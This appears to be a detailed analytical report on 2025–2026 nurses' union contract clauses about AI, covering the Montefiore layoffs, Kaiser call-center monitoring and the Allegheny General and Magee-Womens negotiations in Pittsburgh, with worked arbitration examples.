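Under the contract at NewYork-Presbyterian, nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation may follow their own clinical judgment. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the hospital and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber (2026) quotes and attacks this wording in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*.

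Montefiore's similar clause applies if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or interferes with nurses' ability to care for patients. In either case, Montefiore is supposed to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts", according to *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026). NYSNA's announcement mentions safeguards at Mount Sinai but doesn't describe them. The other two clauses share so much wording that the union probably proposed the same text to all three hospital systems, so Mount Sinai's clause may well be similar.

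The quoted wording requires the hospitals to talk with the union, but not to keep jobs, delay purchases or tell the union about purchases. Federal law already requires employers to bargain over the effects of decisions they are free to make alone, and "meet and discuss" is, if anything, weaker than "bargain". The clause mainly adds a route to arbitration if the hospital refuses to meet.

Whether the meeting must come before the job loss is also open to argument. The word "avoid" suggests that it should, because a hospital can't avoid a loss that has already happened. But the duty arises when AI "causes" a loss, so a hospital could reply that there is nothing to discuss until the jobs are gone. NewYork-Presbyterian's version also includes the word "directly", so that hospital has a further defense whenever it has a second reason for a cut, such as a budget shortfall.

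### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The 12 nurses worked in utilization review at Montefiore's three Bronx campuses. They read patients' charts, assembled the medical case for a treatment and submitted it to the insurer, then appealed if the insurer refused to pay. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) points out that this work protects patients from unexpected bills and protects the hospital's income. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had been a nurse at Montefiore for 39 years and had spent the last six in this job.

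When the nurses returned from the strike in February, they had to start using a tool from Datavant, a health data company, that is used to send patients' information to insurers faster. Shuler said in Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) that they thought the tool was meant to clear the backlog from the strike. After the number of cases returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it. The nurses alerted their union representatives to the change, but Shuler said management did not respond.

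On May 6 a union representative told the nurses that Montefiore planned to eliminate their positions. On May 28 the hospital sent them letters giving 45 days' notice. In the letters, it promised help in finding "suitable positions" under the contract but did not guarantee anyone a job, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). The layoffs took effect on July 12.

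Shuler, quoted in NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), wanted Montefiore to call off the layoffs, leave the final review to a licensed nurse, treat AI as an aid and talk with the people who do the work. She later said the job often involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans, which AI would struggle to handle, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

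Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and said it was always investing in technology to improve care. A spokesperson described the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". That description fits sending records better than it fits an appeal, which requires someone to decide which facts in a long chart show that a patient needed two more days in the hospital.

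Nurses expect the software to fail on such complicated cases. No figures yet compare denied claims before and after the change, so the fear is untested. Montefiore has a strong financial reason to win its appeals, so it should notice if it loses many of them under the new process. But it may notice late, and a patient whose surgery the insurer never approves can lose more than the hospital does.

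The nurses also objected to giving Datavant access to medical records. In May the company agreed to pay $900,000 to settle a class action over a 2024 data breach. The union also worries about patients' immigration status because, it says, Datavant has partnerships with Palantir, a contractor for the federal immigration authorities. Montefiore said the program had no connection to Palantir, and the Bronx Times could not confirm a direct link between Datavant and Palantir.

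### Whether the software counts as AI

Ajita Mathew, a nurse with 20 years at Montefiore, said management had told nurses that the Datavant program was not AI. They heard that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a chart, which would then go to the insurer, but she could not tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine. Datavant's website describes the program as an AI platform, Prism reported. A hospital spokesperson did not address whether it used AI.

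By December executives had a different argument, Hughes reported. They said they did not know exactly which technology Datavant, which handles the hospital's patient records, used for the work, so the AI clause might not apply. That argument could succeed. In a dispute over a contract's meaning, the union normally has to prove its case, and here it would have to prove that AI caused the job losses. The union can ask Montefiore for relevant information, but Datavant has the best evidence, and Montefiore can't provide information it doesn't have.

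If Datavant turned out to do the work with lower-paid clerks and ordinary software, the nurses would have lost their jobs to outsourcing rather than AI, and the AI clause would not help them. Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's board, says the hospital is giving the work to a company that "heavily uses A.I." That may persuade an arbitrator, but it concerns the company as a whole, and the clause requires a link between AI and these 12 jobs.

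The nurses have filed a grievance arguing that Montefiore did not meet with them over the changes, and the case was still open in early December. In the meantime the union has relied on public pressure. Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the City Council's labor committee, called on Montefiore to halt the layoffs and discuss its plans with the nurses. Jeffrey Dinowitz, a state legislator who said he generally does not object to new technology in health care, predicted that if the hospital got away with it, it would "keep doing it over and over again".

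National Nurses United, NYSNA's parent union, regards the Montefiore layoffs as some of the first AI-related layoffs among its members, according to LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx*. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reported that activists planned a protest at Montefiore on September 4 as part of a national day of action, which also called for a single-payer health system.

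### The argument over the contract's value

The harshest criticism of the New York clauses comes from the World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a small party that opposes the union's leaders and wants nurses to organize without them. Schreiber wrote there in February, months before the Montefiore layoffs became public, that the NewYork-Presbyterian clause offered "discussions" but no concrete job protections. In July the site argued that the layoffs proved him right.

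NYSNA responded that Montefiore had broken the contract. Kalathil called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike". When the strike ended, Hagans had said that the fight to enforce the contracts was only beginning.

Schreiber's reading of the text is correct. If Montefiore had met with the union in March and then sent the same letters, the union would probably have had nothing to take to arbitration, except perhaps a claim of bad faith. But a right to a meeting still has some value. Between February and May the nurses knew that something had changed and could not get an explanation. A meeting in those months might have produced a compromise, such as a licensed nurse on the final review, and would at least have forced Montefiore to explain what Datavant's software does.

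If the union wins, the arbitrator will probably order the meeting that never took place. The arbitrator might also restore the jobs, with back pay, until the two sides have met. The quoted wording would not justify making the jobs permanent.

The contract's staffing standards could not protect utilization review nurses, because they don't have patients assigned to them as ward nurses do. The slogan about a real nurse at the bedside did not apply to them either. Nurses who work on paperwork, insurance or the telephone are therefore more at risk of being replaced by software than ward nurses, and they depend more on the exact wording of an AI clause.

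### Munson: bargaining before the software arrives

Nurses at Munson Hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, also raised AI. When their union reached a tentative agreement, the hospital had not yet bought AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nursing, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital, why was AI on the table?* (2026). The union's president, Laura Nilsson, had told a town hall in March, "What we don't want technology to do is replace nursing judgment." She also did not want it to take jobs.

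James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, gave the example of a blood pressure cuff that sits badly on a patient's arm. If the reading goes straight into the record, software may base a decision on a false number, but a nurse in the room would see that the cuff was out of place. The predictive alerts that other hospitals already use have the same problem, since a good model can still give a bad warning when its data are wrong.

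Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, took part in the negotiations and was more hopeful. She said AI could ease two sources of burnout by reducing administrative work and supporting clinical decisions. She wanted to use technology "where it makes sense" and to respect clinicians' experience. Neither side asked the other to give up much, because Nilsson accepted that technology was coming and Standfest did not propose to replace anyone.

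Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University who studies AI in hospitals, told the station that managers often buy a tool and hand it to nurses who had no part in choosing it. He also said that very few studies examine the accuracy of AI in health care. Such studies are scarcer for nurses' documentation software than for sepsis alerts, which researchers have tested at many hospitals.

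The Michigan Nurses Association said that the tentative contract included "guardrails around AI and technology" and that details would follow the members' vote. "Guardrails" could mean a veto or a promise to hold meetings, so the word isn't evidence of a strong clause. Munson's nurses chose a good time to bargain, because a hospital gives up little by accepting rules for software it hasn't bought, while one with a signed software contract and a half-finished rollout has money to lose. But nobody yet knows which tools the clause will have to govern, so the negotiators have to write it in general terms.

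### Kaiser's advice nurses

In California, some nurses had already worked for years with software that monitors them. The nurses' union CNA began contract talks with Kaiser Permanente in July 2026 on behalf of 25,000 nurses, including about 1,000 in call centers who advise patients by telephone and decide how urgently each caller needs care. CNA's members at Kaiser are separate from the Alliance unions that signed the 2025 agreement on AI, and they have been far more confrontational, holding a one-day strike against AI in March.

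Seven current and former advice nurses told The Markup that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call length counts toward a monthly score (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*, 2026). Calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. Other software is meant to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive.

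Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour, until the police reached him. She knew the call would hurt her average call time for weeks. Another nurse, fearing a reprimand, stopped comforting an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. Sanchez had not seen Kaiser fire anyone over long calls, but she thought the pressure could drive nurses to quit or retire early.

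AI had a smaller part in this than one might think from the nurses' general complaint. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing a tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' and patients' voices. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition against it, and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. Timing calls is a much older practice that needs no AI, so a clause that covered only AI would leave the 15-minute pressure in place.

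Kaiser disputes the central claim. A spokesperson said Kaiser "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" or enforce limits on call time, and that people review and oversee any tools used in its call centers. Kaiser would not answer questions about the empathy tool or give details of its internal systems.

The nurses' accounts are specific and agree with one another, and several of the nurses had attended colleagues' performance meetings as union representatives. They were also speaking as their union prepared to bargain. Kaiser's denial covers less than it seems to, because a manager could question a nurse about one long call without using her average. The monthly score sheets would show whether call length counts.

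Nobody has shown that shorter calls harm Kaiser's patients. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about call times, but patients who received too little advice may not know it, and the nurses don't find out what happens after a call ends. There is better evidence of an effect on workers. A 2023 survey of call centers in four countries, by researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities, found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor staff had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Kaiser's nurses say they once had about ten minutes to finish their notes or recover after a hard call and now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy.

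CNA's existing contract requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology. The union says it isn't always notified, so it asks members to report unfamiliar tools and is trying to keep its own count of the AI in use. According to The Markup, this monitoring helped CNA push back against the empathy tool and stop a pilot program that would have used cameras in place of the staff who sit with confused patients. The union has also looked to the California legislature, where a bill under consideration in July would require health care employers to give workers a yearly list of automated systems and would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding those systems.

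### Which clauses bind an employer

The duty at Montefiore depends on proof that AI caused a loss of staff, so the hospital can dispute both what counts as AI and what caused the cut. A duty that begins when a hospital introduces new technology avoids both disputes. Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn, where Hagans works, must consult nurses before it fully introduces new technology. When it wanted to bring in an AI-powered thermometer, it had to start with a trial, according to NYSNA. A thermometer matters less than 12 jobs, and the account is the union's own, but the clause changed what the hospital did while it was still easy to change course.

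A clause like Maimonides' might have helped Montefiore's nurses more in February, since nobody disputes that Datavant's tool was new. But the hospital could still have consulted them and then cut their jobs. To prevent that, the nurses would have needed a right of consent, which the union that Healthcare Brew interviewed says it has at Mission Hospital, or a ban on layoffs that applied whether the work went to software or to a contractor.

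It is clear when Kaiser's notice clause applies, but Kaiser still appears to have failed to give notice at times. Without notice, CNA has to rely on its own inventory. Kaiser also refused to give The Markup a list of its AI systems, which is a bad sign for the nurses.

The right to follow their own clinical judgment doesn't necessarily protect nurses from lower performance scores when they use it. Pa Vue, a Kaiser advice nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses get lower scores after they went against the software's recommendations. NewYork-Presbyterian's clause lets a nurse use her judgment, but the part Schreiber described doesn't mention evaluations. To protect her from lower scores, a contract could also bar managers from counting such disagreements against her. NYSNA says its later 2026 contract at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital also includes AI safeguards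 that protect clinical judgment.

Violations of staffing rules carry the clearest financial penalty. In February an arbitrator awarded nearly $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. The union could prove its case by counting nurses and patients, without establishing how any software worked. The award came at least two years after some of the shifts, and Schreiber reported that the hospital appealed and would not pay in the meantime. The Brooklyn Methodist contract addresses one cause of such delays by preventing the hospital from rejecting arbitrators.

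## The Allegheny General agreement, August to October 2026

Complaints about short staffing also brought dozens of Allegheny General's nurses to the park across the street from the hospital on August 31, 2026, the day before talks on a new contract were due to start. Eight weeks later, the nurses had a contract with an AI clause and had not gone on strike.

### From the first rally to the vote

Jeff Perry, a nurse who may work in any of ten units on a given day, told the August rally that he was sometimes responsible for six heart-attack and stroke patients. Goldstein reported that the national standard is four. On other days Perry worked in the step-down unit, one level below intensive care, helping with patients when intensive care had no room for them.

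Annale Yobbi, the union's chapter president, said the hospital had budgeted for 395 patients a day in 2024, 401 in 2025 and 417 in 2026. She said the real number was "significantly higher" but did not give it. At one nurse to four patients, the budgeted increase of 22 patients since 2024 requires five or six more nurses on every shift.

The nurses rallied again on October 9, four days before their contract was due to expire. Joesbury put the turnout at about 100 nurses, while WPXI's *Allegheny General Hospital nurses rally as union contract nears expiration* (2026) reported hundreds. Kelsey Madden, a nurse on the bargaining committee, said the two sides had settled some issues but not the "big-ticket items". The union promised a strike vote on October 15 if there was no deal by then.

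The hospital and its nurses had not reached an agreement, and the nurses voted 99% in favor of authorizing a strike. By then they had extended the old contract to October 30. They also planned an informational picket, a demonstration without a work stoppage, for October 29, according to WPXI's *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to hold informational picket, authorize strike* (2026). A hospital union must give ten days' notice of a strike, so the nurses' union would have had to give notice by about October 20 to walk out when the extension ended. Allegheny Health Network (AHN) called the vote a normal part of negotiations and said it was confident of a fair agreement.

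The nurses ratified the contract on October 26, three days before the planned picket. Nurses at Jefferson Einstein Philadelphia Hospital had settled just as quickly in June, ratifying a contract the week after they authorized a strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The timing suggests the strike votes helped, though both hospitals may have been close to a deal anyway.

### AI's small part in the public campaign

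News reports of the two rallies and the strike vote don't mention AI. The signs on October 9 read "Staffing Should Meet Patient Needs" and "Experience Matters for Quality Care". Madden, who was a software engineer before he became a nurse, spoke about the crowded hospital and the experienced colleagues who had trained him and then left. In New York nine months earlier, striking nurses had carried signs about AI.

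The union publicly demanded more staff, pay that would keep nurses from leaving, and protection of their benefits. After the strike vote, it asked for staffing that matched "the actual number of beds in the hospital, not projected patient volume", WPXI reported. This demand comes closest to the dispute over software, because scheduling programs also start from a forecast. But the union was complaining about the hospital's budget, which can be wrong whether or not the hospital uses AI.

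But rallies don't reliably show everything a union is negotiating. The union had been worried about AI since at least April, when it told PublicSource that hospitals had spent decades cutting the time nurses have with patients and that AI could make this worse. It may have judged that AI wouldn't draw a crowd the way short staffing would, since every nurse at Allegheny General has presumably worked a short-staffed shift. Kane, the New York union leader, acknowledged in her 2025 column that AI clauses may seem unnecessary to people who haven't yet seen the technology in hospitals.

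It is unclear when the two sides settled the AI clause. If they did so before October 9, AI was one of the easier issues. A hospital facing a possible strike over staffing and pay might readily accept an inexpensive AI clause, but such a clause may require little of the hospital. A strict clause, by contrast, would have affected the cameras that AHN had already paid for and installed in most of its patient rooms. The nurses' strong position on staffing is therefore not evidence of a strong AI clause.

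### Pay, staffing and shifts

The contract runs until October 13, 2029. According to union figures reported in Goldstein, it puts $35 million into wages and raises pay by an average of nearly 16% over its term. If the $35 million covers all three years, it comes to about $23,000 for each of the 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. The union had said AHN made $160 million in profits in 2026.

The average raise is smaller than the 23% in the 2023 contract, but the new raises favor experienced nurses. Nurses licensed for more than five years will get at least $8 an hour more. An $8 raise is 20% for a nurse earning $40 an hour, and it is above the average percentage for anyone in this group earning less than $50. At the August rally, Bobbi Jean Ozanick, a stroke nurse, had asked for this kind of investment because the $40 starting wage was attracting new nurses while experienced ones kept leaving.

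The union says the contract also increases staffing levels "across units", but gives no figures for any unit in its summary. The increase could mean lower ratios or more nurses to meet the existing ones. Yobbi had said in August that the hospital needed dozens more nurses a day just to comply with the old contract, so new hires might bring relief even if the ratios stay the same.

AHN also committed to ending forced rotating shifts, which make nurses switch from days to nights within one work week. West Penn Hospital's nurses had already won more steady shifts in an earlier contract, TribLive reported. The new commitment fits Yobbi's description of how the two hospitals' contracts influence each other. She said in *Magee nurses rally to speed up contract talks with UPMC* (Goldstein, 2026) that West Penn's nurses had raised standards in areas where Allegheny General's nurses could then raise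 theirs. Other terms protect the nurses' pensions, paid time off and health benefits.

AHN's statement on the deal did not mention AI or staffing, so the description of the AI agreement comes from the union alone. The network said it was "extremely pleased to have reached a new contract with our represented nurses" and that the deal reflected its "commitment to providing competitive wages and benefits". The omission probably means little, because this looks like a standard statement that the network reuses after each settlement. AHN used almost the same words about the 2023 contract, as Ritenbaugh reported then, and similar ones about West Penn's.

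### What is known about the AI agreement

Goldstein lists the AI agreement between the items on paid time off and rotating shifts, and describes it as the hospital's "first-ever agreement on artificial intelligence to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". That is a reporter's version of a union's summary, and the contract may not use any of those words. The contract's text does not appear to be public.

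The description gives the agreement's purpose but not what the hospital must do. It could refer to a clause forbidding AHN to use software as a reason to exceed a staffing ratio, or to a statement that both sides value ratios and clinical judgment and agree to discuss any concerns.

Some employers write AI terms that weak. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns university employees rather than nurses, lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a joint committee, "without restricting the University's use of AI in any way". A union that signed such a memo could truthfully announce an agreement on AI. Nothing suggests that Allegheny General's nurses accepted terms like Harvard's, but the summary doesn't rule it out.

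It is also unclear whether the agreement is an article of the contract or a separate letter attached to it. A letter can be just as binding, but the union would need to make sure the grievance procedure covers it. Otherwise the hospital could argue that an arbitrator has no authority over a dispute about AI.

The word "first" means the first at this hospital. SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's published highlights of the 2023 contract include no AI clause, which is consistent with that claim. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette also called the deal "a first" in a headline, but it was not the first in the country. Becker's Hospital Review reported that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals had ratified contracts with AI language two years earlier.

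Unions and researchers have used "first" for several other agreements. South Shore's AI clause was the first in a New York nurses' contract in 2025. When nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified their contracts in February 2026, NYSNA, the same union, again announced AI safeguards "for the first time". Kochan and colleagues call Kaiser's agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major health care employer to give workers a voice in every phase of AI's use. These claims can all be true because they refer to different hospitals, states or kinds of agreement.

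Allegheny General's 2003 contract already provided for new talks on staffing ratios after significant technological advances. If that provision survived until 2026, how the new agreement affects it may matter more than the agreement being the first to mention AI.

### An example: when software calls for one nurse fewer

Suppose a unit has 24 patients for a 12-hour day shift and the contract requires one nurse for every four patients, so the unit needs six nurses. The hospital then introduces scheduling software that adds up the patients' acuity scores and calculates that five nurses are enough.

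With five nurses, four would have five patients each and one would have four, an average of 4.8. Each patient would get two and a half hours of a nurse's time per shift instead of three.

The hospital would save one nurse's wages, which at $40 an hour come to $480 a shift before benefits. If the software recommended the same cut for every day and night shift, the unit would save about $350,000 a year. A manager under pressure to control costs would have a good reason to trust the software.

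Under a fixed ratio that software cannot change, the score does not affect the minimum, so the manager must schedule six nurses. If only five are on the shift, each of the four nurses with five patients can use the assignment sheet to show a violation. The union could take that evidence to arbitration without explaining the software.

Winning at arbitration might still not produce a sixth nurse. If the arbitrator only orders the hospital to follow the ratio in future, the hospital keeps the $480 it saved on each short shift until then. A rule that split the missing nurse's wages among the five who worked would remove the saving and give each of them $96 for the shift. Temple University Hospital's contract has a broadly similar rule. A ratio therefore needs a number, a statement that no software can raise it, and a penalty that makes breaking it expensive.

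The software's estimate might also be right, and then the hospital would be paying for a sixth nurse it didn't need. The contract could still use the software to raise staffing above the minimum, but never to lower it. If the scores showed a need for seven nurses on a bad day, the hospital would have to find seven.

Such a clause could make acuity scores useful to the union. The 2003 contract required lighter assignments when care was more complex, but nurses had to persuade managers that the care was more complex. With a score, they could cite the hospital's own number. The union says Allegheny General has the sickest patients in Western Pennsylvania, so accurate scores might help its members more than hurt them.

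If the AI clause only promises discussion, the outcome depends on whether the hospital can change the staffing ratio. If the ratio is fixed elsewhere in the contract, it still protects the nurses, and the AI clause just adds a meeting. If the contract lets the hospital revise ratios when technology changes, the hospital could announce that the unit will now have five nurses on a shift, and the union could ask for a meeting.

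At the meeting, nurses might show, for example, that the software calculates its scores at 5 a.m. and so misses three patients who return from surgery at noon. Managers might then correct the scores and restore the sixth nurse, or they might keep five. As long as they had met in good faith, which the nurses' union says Montefiore failed to do, the union would have no grievance to take to arbitration.

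The union would also need information for the meeting to be useful. 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), the proposal from the Kaleida talks in western New York, called for "reasonable access" to managers and staff who understood a new technology. Without such access, nurses could describe a bad shift but not identify which part of the calculation had caused it.

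The 2003 contract included such a procedure for revising ratios, which required talks but left the final decision to the hospital. If that provision is still in force, the AI agreement could be most valuable by ruling out AI as a reason to increase the number of patients per nurse. A promise to discuss AI would add almost nothing, because the provision already required talks.

The same shortage can arise without AI. If a manager budgets for 20 patients, a ratio of one nurse to four patients requires five nurses. If 24 patients then arrive, each nurse again has 4.8 on average. This is closer to what the nurses complained about in August, and a clause limited to AI would not cover it. The ratio would cover it, but only if the hospital complied, and Yobbi accused the hospital of not complying.

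### An example: when a nurse overrides an alert

Suppose software flags a patient recovering from surgery as likely to fall. The unit's protocol requires flagged patients to stay in bed with an alarm on. His nurse checks his blood pressure, watches him stand and finds him steady. She thinks he needs to walk to recover, so she walks with him to the end of the hall and back, then records her reasons in his chart. Her manager suspends her for one 12-hour shift for ignoring the alert, and she loses $480 in pay at $40 an hour.

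The nurse files a grievance under a clause that protects clinical judgment and bars discipline. The union has to show that she made an assessment, which the chart documents, and that the hospital punished her for acting on it. If the arbitrator agrees, the hospital must cancel the suspension and repay the $480.

A well-written clause would also cover any protocol that an alert triggers. Otherwise a hospital could turn every recommendation into an order by writing a protocol that requires nurses to follow it.

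National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) is a statement of principles, not a contract. It calls for a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge" when doing so is "clinically appropriate" and within the nurse's scope of practice. The right needs some limit, because no hospital could agree to protect a nurse who ignored an alert without looking at the patient. But this limit leaves room for argument over who decides whether an override was appropriate, and when they decide.

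If the patient had fallen on the way back and broken his hip, the manager would probably have concluded that the nurse had judged badly. But the outcome of a decision doesn't prove whether it was sensible. The clause would protect nurses better if it required the arbitrator to consider what the nurse knew at the time. It still couldn't protect them from a lawsuit or from the state's nursing board, because neither the patient nor the board is a party to the contract.

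If the clause only promised discussion, the union could ask for a meeting about fall alerts, and the hospital might agree to change the protocol. The suspension would stand unless the nurse had another defense. She probably would, and she might well win without any AI clause, because most union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause". An arbitrator would typically ask whether the rule was reasonable, whether the nurse knew about it, whether the hospital investigated fairly and whether it punished other nurses for the same thing.

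So the clause's wording matters less here than in the staffing example. A suspended nurse can already challenge her punishment, but nurses may have no way to challenge a lawful change to their ratio. A clause protecting clinical judgment is more useful against pressure short of discipline, such as the lower performance scores that a Kaiser advice nurse described. Just cause generally doesn't cover a low score that doesn't reduce pay, so the clause would have to mention evaluations.

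The nurse must also be able to override the software in practice. In the survey that Healthcare Brew cited, some nurses said they couldn't. A contractual right to disagree with the fall alert has little effect if the alert keeps sounding until someone turns on the bed alarm. The hospital would have to set up the software to let a nurse enter a reason and close the alert.

### How the agreement compares with clauses elsewhere

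The union's summary covers two of the subjects that nurses elsewhere have bargained over. The contract may address others that the summary omits.

| Type of clause | Example elsewhere | In the union's summary of the Allegheny General agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of new technology | California Nurses Association and Kaiser | Not mentioned |
| Review before use | South Shore | Not mentioned |
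| Joint committee | Kaiser and the Alliance | Not mentioned |
| Union consent | Mission, by the union's account | Not mentioned |
| Protection of clinical judgment | University of California, NewYork-Presbyterian | Included, but without details |
| Limits on replacing staff | University of California | Only through staffing ratios |
| Limits on monitoring | Kaleida proposal | Not mentioned |

Unions elsewhere have mostly emphasized a role for nurses in decisions about technology. Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, told Healthcare Brew that nurses needed a say in "any kind of technology that came through the front doors". The Pittsburgh summary instead lists what the agreement protects and mentions no role for nurses in choosing or testing the technology.

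That could be an advantage, because a real ban on using AI to exceed a staffing ratio would bind Allegheny General whether or not it had consulted anyone. South Shore can listen to nurses' recommendations and reject them. The link to ratios is unusual, and it is promising because a broken ratio is much easier to prove than the AI-related loss of staff that the New York clauses require.

But a protection is harder to use without notice. A nurse can see that she has five patients, whatever the reason. She may not know that software has changed the order in which a telesitter, who watches many patients by video, checks their rooms, or that a new model is calculating the risk scores on her screen. With notice, the union would know where to look for effects on clinical judgment, which are much harder to see than short staffing.

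Ratios also don't protect nursing work away from the bedside, as the job cuts at Montefiore showed. Richard Medford, AHN's chief digital information officer, told PublicSource that the network could create call centers where a voice bot checks whether callers have the right level of care and schedules their appointments, "without ever involving a human". He was describing a plan for the network, not a program at Allegheny General.

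The union's summary also leaves these points open:

- **Definition.** The agreement may or may not define AI. The definition would determine whether it covers acuity scores that follow fixed rules, or software run by an outside company.
- **Existing tools.** It may apply only to new technology, or also to tools that AHN had introduced before October 2026, such as its cameras and fall alerts.
- **Recordings.** It is unclear whether managers may use video, audio or charting data to evaluate nurses.
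- **Enforcement.** Nurses may be able to take a violation to arbitration, or only to a committee. No penalty is known.
- **Changes before 2029.** AHN could add several new kinds of AI during the contract. The two sides may have agreed to revisit the terms before it expires, or the nurses may have to rely until then on wording from 2026.

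## Magee-Womens Hospital and Pennsylvania law, November and December 2026

When Allegheny General's nurses celebrated their contract in October, they promised to help the nurses at UPMC Magee-Womens Hospital win one too. Magee is the next test in Pittsburgh because its owner, UPMC, is a different and much larger employer. Goldstein reported that a contract there would be the first for nurses at any UPMC hospital that UPMC had not acquired from another owner. About half of Allegheny County's births take place at Magee, which has become UPMC's most profitable hospital.

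### Eleven months of bargaining

Magee's nurses announced in May 2025 that they wanted a union, citing staffing, retention and poor communication with executives. UPMC argued that some senior nurses were supervisors and so could not vote. The NLRB rejected the argument, and in August the nurses voted 402 to 305 to join SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, according to Axios' *UPMC Magee nurses back union push* (2025). Earlier attempts to organize the hospital had failed. UPMC said it respected the nurses' decision.

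About 900 registered nurses and advanced practitioners, such as nurse-midwives, are now seeking two separate contracts with similar terms. *Staffing is top priority as UPMC Magee-Womens nurses head into 1st contract* (Troy, 2026) reports that when talks opened in January 2026, staffing was their main concern, ahead of better health insurance, longer parental leave and higher pay for experienced staff. The union also surveyed the public about care at the hospital. More than 800 people had answered by early April, and many felt they had not spent enough time with nurses, Pittsburgh's Public Source reported. People who answer a union's survey aren't a fair sample of patients, but their complaint matches the nurses' own. Mariah Park, who works in labor and delivery, told TribLive that she often cares for two women giving birth at once.

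On March 10 the union proposed staffing ratios for each department, including one nurse for every one or two newborns in intensive care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses propose staffing ratios at UPMC hospital*. The union later set a July 4 deadline for a contract, but the date passed without one.

On November 19 the nurses drove a caravan of about a dozen painted vehicles past UPMC's headquarters to a rally near the hospital. Nurses from four other UPMC hospitals joined them. UPMC spokesman Paul Wood said the two sides had held over 40 sessions since January and reached 17 tentative agreements, and would meet again on November 30. Gabi Lukac, a pre-operation nurse, said the nurses had presented all their proposals months earlier and had since heard "excuse after excuse".

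In talks like these, each tentative agreement usually settles one article, so 17 of them could cover much of a contract and still leave staffing and pay unsettled.

### The charge against UPMC

In early December the union accused UPMC of refusing to bargain in good faith. WPXI's *Magee nurses file charges against UPMC* (2026) dates the filing to Wednesday, December 2, while *Magee-Womens nurses file unfair labor practice charges against UPMC* (Weiss, 2026) dates the nurses' allegations to Tuesday. The union says in the charge that it made full proposals on staffing and pay around April 30. It alleges that in 31 sessions since then, UPMC has either failed to respond on those subjects or refused to discuss them until the union settles the contract's noneconomic terms.

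Two weeks earlier, Wood had said on UPMC's behalf that it was committed to bargaining in good faith and planned to continue "a productive discussion around staffing", which implies that the discussion had already begun. The 17 agreements he cited don't show whether it had, since all of them could concern other subjects.

Negotiators often settle the noneconomic articles of a first contract before the economic ones, which is lawful if both sides accept that order. An employer violates the law if it uses that order to avoid bargaining over wages or staffing. The case will probably depend on the negotiators' notes, and above all on whether UPMC ever answered the staffing proposal.

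The NLRB's regional office must first investigate, and it may dismiss the charge. On September 30, the agency approved a request to withdraw an earlier charge against the hospital, filed on March 31, according to the NLRB's *UPMC Magee Women's Hospital* (2026). If the union wins, the NLRB can order UPMC to bargain but can't write a ratio into the contract.

The charge could matter more if the nurses strike, because an employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or staffing but not those who strike over its unlawful conduct. Striking would be less risky for Magee's nurses if the NLRB agreed that UPMC had broken the law and that this had helped cause the strike.

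### Whether AI is part of the talks

AI doesn't appear in public accounts of the union's demands at Magee, in Wood's statement, or in the passages of the charge that WPXI quotes. This is weak evidence that the talks don't cover AI, because coverage of Allegheny General's rallies didn't mention it either, and the contract there has an AI clause. A contract article on technology would normally count as noneconomic, so one could be among the 17 tentative agreements.

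The staffing proposal would in any case limit what UPMC could do with AI. If the contract limited each nurse to one woman in labor, as the union wants, UPMC could not use the time saved by ambient documentation to assign her a second patient in labor.

### Whether one hospital's terms reach another

Annale Yobbi, the union's president at Allegheny General, told the rally that UPMC fears its other nurses will demand whatever Magee's nurses win, and she said UPMC is right.

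The record partly supports her. The $40 wage reached a UPMC hospital but the ratios did not, which suggests that pay spreads between rival employers more easily than staffing rules do.

Benefits can also spread without a contract. UPMC said in September, during the Magee talks, that it would double employees' paid parental leave to four weeks in 2027, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *UPMC to double length of parental leave in 2027* (2026). Longer leave was one of the nurses' demands. An employer might make such a change because of union pressure, or to persuade other workers they don't need a union.

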